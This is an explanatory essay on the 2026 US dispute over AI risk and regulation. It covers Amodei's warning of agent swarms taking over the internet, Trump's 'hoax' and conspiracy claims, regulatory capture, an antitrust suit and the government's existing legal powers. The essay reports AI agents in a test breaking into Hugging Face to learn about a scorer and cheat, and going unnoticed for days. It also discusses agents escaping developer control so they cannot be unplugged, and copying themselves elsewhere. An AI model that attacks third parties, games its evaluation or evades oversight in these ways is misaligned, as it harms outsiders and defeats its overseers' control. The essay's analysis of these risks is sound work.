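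Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but never succeeded against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52 percent for evasion, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had therefore become much better at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection, and Zero Energy measured only its ability to break in.

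This is some comfort to a bank with a good security team, but probably not to a hospital, school or water utility, which can take years to patch its software. An attacker might not need to target them one at a time. In 2024 a single faulty update from a security company, with no attacker involved, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Rahul Madduluri, whose company sells protection against online attacks, argued that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect.

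The safeguards are also less reassuring than they look. They should make it harder for a member of the public to misuse a released model, but the July attack came from inside a company that had switched the safeguards off for a test, and companies will keep needing such tests.

Biology is the other danger people raise most often, and the best experiment on it favors the skeptics. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

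Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) finished the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The prediction that chatbots would turn beginners into virologists by 2025 was wrong, at least for beginners like these.

But the trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further through nearly every stage of the work. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and the result may not hold for the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. The trial also didn't cover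 people who already have training.

The claim that AI cyberattacks are unlikely to cause serious harm is hard to defend. The models can already do much of the work of an attack, many targets are badly defended, and one company has already lost control of its agents for several days. The evidence on biological risks is old and fairly weak, but somewhat reassuring.

### Taking over the internet, or the world

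Amodei's forecast goes much further. He warned that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a large group of hijacked devices controlled remotely without their owners' knowledge. Botnets are old and common. Ten years ago, one called Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak. In March 2026, police in three countries acted against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices between them, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. Even 3 million devices is a small fraction of the internet. Both cases come from 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on the warning.

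Amodei granted that the July attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he thought the agents were already willing enough to attack strangers to cause a catastrophe, and that the attack stayed small because they weren't capable enough to do worse. He argued that capability was growing quickly because AI was helping to build better AI, so a later swarm that was just as willing to attack but more skilled could do enormous damage.

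The argument is weakest where it explains why the damage stayed small. The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn about a scorer, and they pursued the attack less over time partly because they weren't finding anything useful there. A more skillful swarm with the same goal might have cheated on its test sooner. Agents would try to take over the whole internet only if they had a reason to keep expanding.

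Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on such risks, has suggested a motive for agents to spread. An agent trying to get around its developer's rules could arrange to run on computers that the developer doesn't control, so that "they can't unplug you", and then hack or pay for more. This motive is plausible, but it would require agents that plan further ahead than the ones in July, which were mostly trying to pass.

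Security professionals were mostly unconvinced. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quoted several of them. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considered a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it combines so many networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel complained that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how to get from the concept to reality. Notch has a point, since Amodei gave a date and a price but didn't explain how it would happen.

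John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University who studies ways to control AI models, made the best skeptical case. An ordinary botnet can run on doorbell cameras because its software is tiny. The most capable AI models need huge data centers, so few places in the world could host them. A swarm that hijacked ten million cameras could not run such a model on them, so it would still depend on a handful of data centers whose owners could cut it off. Thickstun also told Ortutay that he would be more worried by evidence that a model can copy itself onto other systems and keep running there.

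Thickstun's argument is strong against a takeover by today's best models, but a swarm doesn't have to run on the devices it controls. It could direct millions of them from one rented data center until the owner noticed, and in July it took OpenAI days to notice what was happening in its own. Smaller models also keep improving, and criminals have already switched to freely downloadable ones when a company's safeguards got in their way. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that those attackers still have to pay for computing, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Thickstun's argument depends on computing remaining a tight limit on attackers, so it gives good reason to doubt Amodei's timeline of 6 to 12 months but much less reason to dismiss the danger over the next ten years.

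Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027, so his forecast can't be checked yet. He also wrote "could be capable of", and a swarm might have the ability and never use it. If nothing has happened by the autumn of 2027, people will have reason to trust his dates less, but they still won't know whether he was wrong about the capability.

Even a swarm that controlled the internet would not necessarily control the world, let alone destroy humanity. In January 2026, Amodei made the larger argument by asking readers to imagine millions of AI systems working together at superhuman speed, like a country of geniuses. If such a country chose to, he wrote, it "would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The danger he described depends almost entirely on whether AI systems would make that choice. The July attack is some evidence that AI agents can organize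 against their makers' wishes, but it provides little evidence about whether they would ever want to rule people.

### Huang's objection

Jensen Huang has dismissed predictions of doom as unscientific and, ABC News reported, described the risks of AI as overblown. He is right that no experiment or established theory yields a probability of human extinction from AI, so the numbers researchers give are judgments. But a confident prediction that AI will not take over is also a judgment, and Huang's objection applies to it too.

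Researchers can test parts of the question, such as whether AI agents can escape a sandbox, break into a defended network or copy themselves elsewhere. Recent results on the first two count against Trump's view that the danger is a hoax.

Calling the risks overblown also implies that they exist, so it is different from calling them a hoax. And Huang praised Coxon's courage, which would be odd if he thought Coxon was taking part in a hoax.

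### Whether the people warning believe it

We can't know directly whether Amodei is sincere, so the evidence has to come from what people did, especially when it went against their own interests. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. It was applying a framework it had first published in December 2023, long before its models came near that level, so it hadn't invented the category for Astra. Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that the rating led to a delay in Astra's launch. Calling a model too dangerous to release is also excellent advertising, but a company that wanted only the advertising could have skipped the delay.

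OpenAI had even less to gain from the Hugging Face incident, which made it look careless. It also could not have made the story up alone, because Hugging Face had published its own evidence five days before OpenAI admitted anything. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

Amodei's record also fits sincerity better than fraud. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticized "doomerism", meaning quasi-religious thinking about AI risk, and complained that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024. In September he put a date on his own warning, which a hoaxer would have reason to avoid because everyone will be able to check it within a year. He also told CBS that the industry had long hidden the technology's risks from the public.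 If he's right, the companies were concealing danger, the opposite of what Trump alleged.

Amodei's forecast may still be wrong, since sincere people often make mistakes and someone who has spent twelve years thinking about AI may well overrate its power. The phrase "the entire internet" can fairly be called an exaggeration, and several of the security experts more or less called it one. Trump, however, alleged deception and offered no evidence for it.

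### The comparison with climate change

Trump suggested that the people calling for AI guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he considers another hoax. But thermometers, satellites and ocean buoys have recorded the warming, and the physics behind it is well over a century old. Even if the climate warnings had been wrong, that would not be evidence about what AI agents can do.

The comparison does expose a weakness in the argument that AI could take over, though Trump didn't mention it. Climate scientists can compare decades of their models' predictions with what happened, but there are no past AI takeovers to test predictions against and no agreed theory of when one would happen. Well-informed researchers disagree about whether a takeover is possible. So a person can fully accept climate science and still think Amodei is mistaken.

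The cyber evidence is closer to the climate case, because people can measure it and watch it change from one model to the next. It is enough to reject Trump's claim that nothing bad is likely to happen, and the conduct of the people giving the warnings is enough to reject the label "hoax". Nobody has settled whether AI could one day take over the world. Trump may turn out to be right that it couldn't, but in September 2026 he had no more proof of that than Amodei had of the opposite.

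## Whether there is a conspiracy, and why companies ask to be regulated

A conspiracy is a secret agreement to do something harmful or illegal. Suppose a town plans a highway, and three farmers object because it would cut through their fields. They share an interest, but they may never have spoken to each other. A biologist objects too, but to protect a rare frog. If all four sign a petition and hire a lobbyist, they are coordinating in the open, which is ordinary politics. They become conspirators if they secretly agree to pay an engineer to invent a fault in the plans.

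So to prove a conspiracy, Trump would have to show that AI's opponents made an agreement, hid it and meant harm by it. Showing that many people oppose AI, or even that some of them work together, isn't enough. He also treated the people who fight data centers and the executives who want to slow AI down as one group, though the evidence about each is quite different.

### Opposition to data centers

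Far more people oppose data centers than anyone could organize in secret. NBC News (2026) released a Decision Desk poll of more than 7,000 adults on September 6, eight days before Trump's posts. Forty-five percent strongly opposed having a data center built in their area, and only 9 percent strongly favored it. Seventy percent said they were more worried than excited about AI, as did 64 percent of Republicans.

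Other pollsters got similar results. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that in May, seven in ten people opposed a local data center and 48 percent strongly opposed one. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people released the same day as Trump's posts, found 65 percent opposed and 11 percent in favor. About a quarter of its respondents neither supported nor opposed construction, which may explain the lower opposition.

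Trump called the critics "Radical Left Dumocrats". But Republicans in the UMass poll opposed having a data center nearby by 52 percent to 18, and even Trump's strongest supporters opposed it by 42 percent to 25.

The reasons people gave were mostly local and practical. UMass respondents mentioned natural resources, land, disruption and utility bills, along with a general distrust of the AI industry. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a report from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, also found worries about energy and water, and most respondents wanted data center construction slowed or halted. A majority of the same sample used AI at least once a day, so plenty of people like AI well enough to use it but don't want data centers built.

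In CBS News' June poll, *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, few respondents said they knew a lot about data centers. Poorly informed people are easier to mislead, and some of their fears may be exaggerated. But people can be wrong about how much water a data center uses without anyone having conspired to deceive them.

The best reason to suspect a conspiracy is how fast opinion on data centers changed. In August 2025, a poll by the news site Heatmap found registered voters evenly split on having one near them. By May 2026, 71 percent were against and 21 percent in favor. Masley (2026) gives these figures in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* and notes that more and more people thought the backlash couldn't be entirely homegrown.

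In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the opposition to data centers was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". The investor Gavin Baker suggested on the *All-In Podcast* that the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. Brumfiel (2026) reported both remarks for NPR in *The theory taking the rich by storm* and found little direct evidence for the theory. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee went further, claiming "strong evidence" that influence campaigns linked to China were partly fueling the opposition, according to *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers* (Scott, 2026).

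There is some evidence for this. In June, OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of likely Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT to write material against data centers the previous winter. OpenAI thought a private Chinese firm probably ran them for provincial government clients. OpenAI needs data centers, so it has a reason to publicize such a finding, but there's no particular reason to doubt it. If OpenAI is right, these people secretly coordinated to deceive Americans, which meets the definition of a conspiracy.

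Masley, a blogger who has often defended AI against environmental criticism, thinks it didn't have much effect. He went through the reports that people were sharing as proof and found a few small organizations running ineffective bot farms, some negative coverage in Chinese state media, and a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party who funds fringe groups in the United States, including CodePink, a left-wing antiwar group. Masley acknowledged that groups in this network had helped block data centers in one or two places.

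If voters split evenly in August 2025, no more than half were opposed, so opposition rose by at least 21 points in nine months, or more than 30 million registered voters. A few bot accounts with a small audience can't plausibly explain a change of that size, and CodePink is unlikely to have influenced Trump's strongest supporters. Foreign money could still matter in a particular county, where a few well-funded organizers might sway a zoning board, and officials should look into such cases.

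Trump's own argument was that only China is happy about the campaign. China may well be pleased, but benefiting from the campaign doesn't mean that China caused it.

### The executives' campaign

The call to slow AI down was made in public. Amodei published his essay under his own name, his rivals answered on social media within hours, and more than a thousand employees had signed a public letter in July. Musk and Altman are also unlikely partners in a conspiracy, since Musk sued OpenAI in 2024.

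None of this rules out private conversations. Rivals do sometimes conspire, as in price-fixing cartels. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the idea for weeks, and outsiders don't know what the companies told one another during that time. But people hiding an agreement don't usually publish an essay asking the government to allow one.

Trump's evidence was a question about why the leaders of an industry would ask for regulation that could destroy it, which Stan quoted in full. As an argument, it goes roughly like this:

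1. The leaders of the AI industry are asking for regulation.
2. That regulation, if the government enforced it strongly, would bankrupt their companies.
3. Nobody sincerely asks for something that would bankrupt their own company.
4. So the leaders have a motive that they aren't admitting.

It's broadly true that the companies asked for regulation. The claim about bankruptcy is the weakest part of the argument, because companies could keep training and selling models under Amodei's plan.

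The claim that nobody sincerely asks for ruinous rules is usually right, but it has a relevant exception. Suppose the owner of a chemical plant comes to believe that her plant and the one across the river might each blow up the town where she and her family live. Closing her own plant would leave the other running, so she could sincerely ask for an inspector with the power to close both. Amodei and Altman describe their position in much the same way. People can doubt that they mean it, but their request isn't strange if they do.

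Trump also implied that nothing like this had happened in the history of business. He may be right that no industry has asked for its own destruction, but companies have often asked for rules they expected to survive. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Its smaller rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand.

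### Vance's "Trojan horse"

Vice President JD Vance raised a suspicion closer to the Philip Morris case. That same Monday morning, he told reporters he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", which seemed to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", Boak reported. Vance named no companies and didn't explain what he thought they would gain, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He also said that AI obviously has risks and that he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules, so he was urging caution about who writes the regulation more than opposing it.

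Trump thought the rules would ruin the companies, while Vance suspected they were a Trojan horse that would help them. The same rule can't both bankrupt Anthropic and help it. If Trump is right about the effects, greed can't explain why the companies asked for regulation, and sincerity is one of the few explanations left. Trump has no reason to worry about "oblivion" if Vance is right.

The two views can be reconciled through Trump's condition, "if strongly implemented". A company might call for strict rules in public while expecting mild ones, and so look responsible while giving up little. This seems to me the most serious version of the suspicion, and it can be tested by comparing what the companies ask for in public with what they ask for in private.

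### How regulation can help the companies it restrains

Economists use the term **regulatory capture** for regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. David Sacks used the term to criticize *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's November plan for legislation, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The best known of several ways capture can happen is through a compliance cost that is the same for every company.

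Suppose a large AI company has revenue of $10 billion a year and a small one has $50 million. Each keeps 20 percent as profit, so the large company makes $2 billion and the small one $10 million. Suppose also that a new law requires every AI company to pay for evaluators, security audits and regular reports, which cost $20 million a year whatever the company's size.

The large company's profit falls by 1 percent, to $1.98 billion. The small company now loses $10 million a year and has to close. If the law closes three such companies and the large company picks up all their customers at its usual margin, it gains $30 million in profit. After paying for its own compliance, it is $10 million better off than with no law. It also no longer faces the risk that one of the three will overtake it.

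This example works only if the small companies have to pay. A law that exempted companies with revenue below, say, $500 million would cost the large one money without bringing it new customers. In September, Amodei asked for narrow rules that would apply to the other frontier companies. Most of those are very large, so such rules are poorly suited to this kind of capture. They could still apply to a promising newcomer that has to spend heavily on computing before it has much revenue, depending on where Congress sets the threshold.

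A limit on speed could help the leaders in another way. If every company has to improve its models slowly, whoever is ahead when the limit begins will probably stay ahead, and all of them can spend less on competing. Customers would then pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly. Exempting small companies wouldn't prevent this, since the large companies benefit from the limits on each other.

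### The evidence on motives

By the summer of 2026, some companies had an ordinary commercial reason to want written rules, which are much easier to plan around than an official's mood. AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on Politico's reporting. Wanting predictable rules is self-interested, but it isn't regulatory capture, because small companies benefit from them too.

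The best evidence for Vance's suspicion appeared a month after he voiced it. On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

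In June, Amodei had said publicly that the government should be able to block dangerous AI. The draft allowed this, but a lot would depend on how a judge interpreted the word "imminent". In September, Amodei forecast that the danger of an internet takeover was 6 to 12 months away. A government lawyer might struggle to persuade a court that a danger a year away is imminent, and by the time it plainly was, blocking the model might be too late.

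The bill suggests that Anthropic wanted milder regulation than its public warnings implied, but it's much weaker evidence that the company wanted to shut out smaller rivals. Letting evaluators work without a license would tend to make them cheaper, which helps small companies most, although it could also let a large company shop around for a lenient one. Overriding state laws would spare every company from following several sets of rules.

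The secrecy doesn't make this a conspiracy either, because companies often hand draft bills to members of Congress without publishing them. I think the public would be better off seeing such drafts, particularly those from a company that asks people to trust its warnings. But the members who receive a draft can rewrite it, reject it or give it to a reporter, as somebody evidently did here.

On the other side, the companies had accepted some disadvantages. OpenAI delayed its Astra model and put off selling shares to the public, which hurt it more than its competitors. According to Boak, Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness" and conceded that pacing would have drawbacks. The executives also antagonized a president who had shown he was willing to punish Anthropic. They could have gotten good publicity at less risk to themselves by making vague promises.

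These costs are limited evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the delay was for safety, and a company may accept a loss this year to gain a protected position later. Anthropic was still preparing to sell its own shares.

Many people outside the companies also wanted limits, and most of them had no AI company to protect from competition. In the NBC poll, 81 percent said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found 86 percent support for independent safety standards for AI companies. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slowly. Later that month, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*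 (2026) reported similar unease.

The economist Bruce Yandle described this sort of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked the same laws because they could sell more on Sundays. The bootleggers' profits didn't make the Baptists insincere. In the AI dispute, one person can have both motives. Amodei may believe that AI could kill people and also prefer a law that Anthropic can accept.

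That seems to me the most likely reading of the evidence, so Vance's caution is more useful than Trump's accusation. Congress can check whether a bill exempts small companies, who chooses the evaluators and whether the government can act in time, and it can fix whatever is wrong without knowing what Amodei privately wants.

### The antitrust lawsuit

On Friday, September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, alleging a conspiracy. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result.

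The plaintiffs date most of the coordination to September 12, the day of Amodei's essay and the replies to it. They trace its beginnings to the July letter, whose signers had acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to one company slowing down by itself or to several asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

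They also don't share Trump's view of the danger. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. He and Amodei both think the technology may be deadly, but they disagree about whether competition makes it safer. Competition gives companies a reason to avoid embarrassing accidents, but also a reason to release their next models before their rivals do. The July letter was about the pressure to release first.

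Under antitrust law, an agreement between companies can be an illegal "conspiracy" even if they make it openly. The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough without facts that suggest one.

The public statements look like weak evidence by that standard, since neither Musk nor Hassabis committed his company to anything. Altman promised to match Anthropic on admitting evaluators, but a company can do that without slowing down. His hint to Fortune about a coordinated plan helps the plaintiffs more, and private messages between the companies, if any exist, could help even more.

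The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment the day after the filing. The suit's allegations were still unproven, and a judge had yet to decide whether they described an agreement and whether the four plaintiffs could represent everyone else.

The waiver Amodei had requested was meant to prevent this problem. He wrote that officials wouldn't have to take part in the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman thought OpenAI could begin without one. That is sound as long as OpenAI acts alone, but the lawsuit shows that companies can be sued if they even appear to act together.

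Amodei's chances of getting a waiver from Congress looked poor. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who often criticizes technology companies, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give them one, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

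In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued guidance that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. Similar guidance could cover warnings about a model that escapes its test environment, since sharing those doesn't restrict what anyone sells. An agreement to limit how fast companies develop AI would be much harder to cover. In either case, the agencies would only be stating what they intend to do, so subscribers could still sue.

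## What legal power the government already has over AI companies

Trump wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, but he named no laws. The claim is still his best answer to Amodei, because Congress has less reason to pass a new law if officials can already stop a company from doing something dangerous. That argument doesn't depend on any claim about hoaxes or conspiracies.

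It matters whether officials can use a legal power before harm occurs or only afterward. A state can jail a drunk driver after a crash, but it can also refuse a license to someone who fails the driving test. No federal law requires a license to train or release an AI model, so officials who want to control one have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as catching hackers or keeping weapons technology out of foreign hands.

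### Criminal law

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 lists three federal crimes by number. Section 1030 of the criminal code, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers breaking into computers or damaging them without permission. Section 1343 covers wire fraud, or using electronic communications to cheat people out of money or property. It carries up to 20 years in prison. Section 1028 covers fraud involving identity documents and other people's identities.

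These laws work well against a criminal who uses AI. If someone tells an AI agent to hack into a bank, prosecutors can treat the agent much like any other hacking tool. The order instructs the attorney general to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", which describes customers who misuse AI better than it describes the AI companies.

A developer is much harder to prosecute, because the main hacking offenses require a person to have broken in on purpose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July aren't people under criminal law, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. A prosecutor could argue that the staff were reckless to continue the test after an alert. That probably wouldn't be enough, since even the offense of recklessly damaging a computer requires intentional access.

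Prosecutors can charge attempts and conspiracies, so they don't always have to wait for a hacker to succeed. But releasing a model that could help hackers isn't a federal crime in itself, even if the developer knows how capable the model is. Fear of prosecution may make executives more careful, but it doesn't let officials halt a release.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A company that advertised a chatbot as safe for children when its own tests showed otherwise would be deceiving people. A company that left customers' data unprotected might be acting unfairly,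 even if it had never promised to protect that data.

The FTC used this authority on AI companies in 2026. It opened an investigation that summer, and on October 14, a month after Trump's posts, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

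On October 26 the agency went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to a spokesperson who didn't name them. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day, and it warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

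This partly supports Trump's position. The FTC needed no new law to demand the documents, and at least one company expected the investigation to affect its products. But the FTC was slow. It issued the subpoenas twelve weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and was still collecting evidence at the end of October.

The requested marketing materials would let the FTC compare what the companies told the public with what their internal documents show. If OpenAI's records contradicted its assurance that its released products would have caught the July attack, for example, the agency might have a deception case. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that publishes detailed safety commitments is more exposed to a deception charge than one that promises nothing.

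The agency could still accuse the second company of unfairness, but it would have to show which consumers were likely to suffer. In July the direct victim was another business, which was an incidental obstacle to the agents.

The FTC can ask a federal judge for an injunction before any harm occurs if it has reason to believe that a company is about to break the law. A judge can grant a temporary injunction within days, but gathering enough evidence to persuade the judge takes months. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has agreed with other officials that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, Curi reported, but Congress never gave the agency the job of approving AI systems.

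### Export controls

The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends sensitive goods, software or know-how abroad. The reason is usually that the item or the buyer is on a list, or that the buyer might put the item to a forbidden use. Officials created the rules about use in the early 1990s to cover widely available products that could also serve dangerous purposes, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee can also count as an export, even inside the company's own building.

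Export controls are the only power that officials have used to shut off a leading commercial AI model. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for a particular export. It has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). On June 12, 2026, it sent one to Anthropic, requiring a license before any foreign person could use the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

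The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. The department ended the restriction on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

The letter required very little procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed it and that none needed to. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global (2026) reported. His testimony supports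 Trump's claim about regulatory power.

The Commerce Department's legal justification for the letter relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, allows it to require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

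Both are a stretch. Someone in Toronto who uses Fable 5 sends it text and gets text back, while the model stays on Anthropic's computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, the department had said that this kind of remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill would seem unnecessary if the department already had that power.

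The letter also covered every foreign person, though the regulation concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown found a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do. But the danger that Russian spies could misuse a model does little to justify stopping a Canadian law office from using it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. It dropped the case once Anthropic's foreign customers regained access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane. So no judge ruled on whether the department had the power it used, and War on the Rocks, a national security publication, described the question as unsettled. Another company might fight the next letter and win, or it might comply first and argue afterwards, as Anthropic did.

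Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the June letter "standardless". Kessler responded to such criticism by saying that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security.

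Kessler's view has some merit, because a broad old law can cover a danger that nobody predicted. If Congress had passed a detailed AI law in 2023, it might well have concentrated on chatbots that give bad advice, and it might not have covered a swarm of agents breaking into another company. But under a broad law, companies can't tell in advance what will prompt a letter, so they have trouble making their models safe enough to avoid one.

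### The Defense Production Act and government contracts

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure the military could get what it needed. Under the act, according to the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, the president can require companies to fill defense orders ahead of all others, and can use loans and subsidies to expand production of essential goods. The president can use these powers when national defense requires it, so the government can act well before any harm occurs.

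However, the act is much better suited to making companies produce things than to stopping them from doing so. In theory, the government could delay a model by claiming the developer's computers for military work, but a court would probably ask what defense need this served.

The act might be more useful for what Amodei had asked for, because it lets companies make voluntary agreements, under government supervision, that would normally violate antitrust law. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. A safety agreement among AI companies might qualify, though nobody has tested this, and Trump would find it awkward to make that finding when he had just called the danger a hoax.

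The act also lets the government demand information from industry. Joe Biden used this power in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required the developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The law firm Linklaters read this as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation.

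Biden's order required companies to report alarming test results to the government, but it didn't let the government block a model's release. By revoking the order, Trump gave up a source of warnings. That loss matters because officials can't use an export letter or an injunction against a danger they haven't heard about.

The government can also refuse to buy a company's AI products. Agencies decide which products they use and on what terms, and section 4713 of the federal contracting laws lets an agency head exclude a supplier that poses a security risk. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists this among the provisions the Pentagon used against the company. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record for that designation "slim"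 in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Excluding a supplier can take effect quickly and doesn't require any harm to have happened. But it only controls what the government and its contractors use, so a company that lost every federal contract could still sell the same model to everyone else.

The Institute for Law & AI surveyed most of these powers and others, such as the president's emergency powers over foreign trade, in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It thought some of them could perform some functions of a licensing system, but that a robust system "would almost certainly require new legislation".

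### Trump's order of June 2, 2026

Trump replaced Biden's order with *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to set up a way of examining advanced models before release. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would decide which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The agencies would also design a voluntary framework for developers.

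A company can ask whether the framework covers a model it is developing. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners would get the model early so that they could protect hospitals, banks and other critical services against it.

This is weaker than it sounds because 30 days is the maximum, so a company that gave the government one day would still comply with the order. An earlier version had allowed 90, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). But the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, so the government might have more than a month before the public does.

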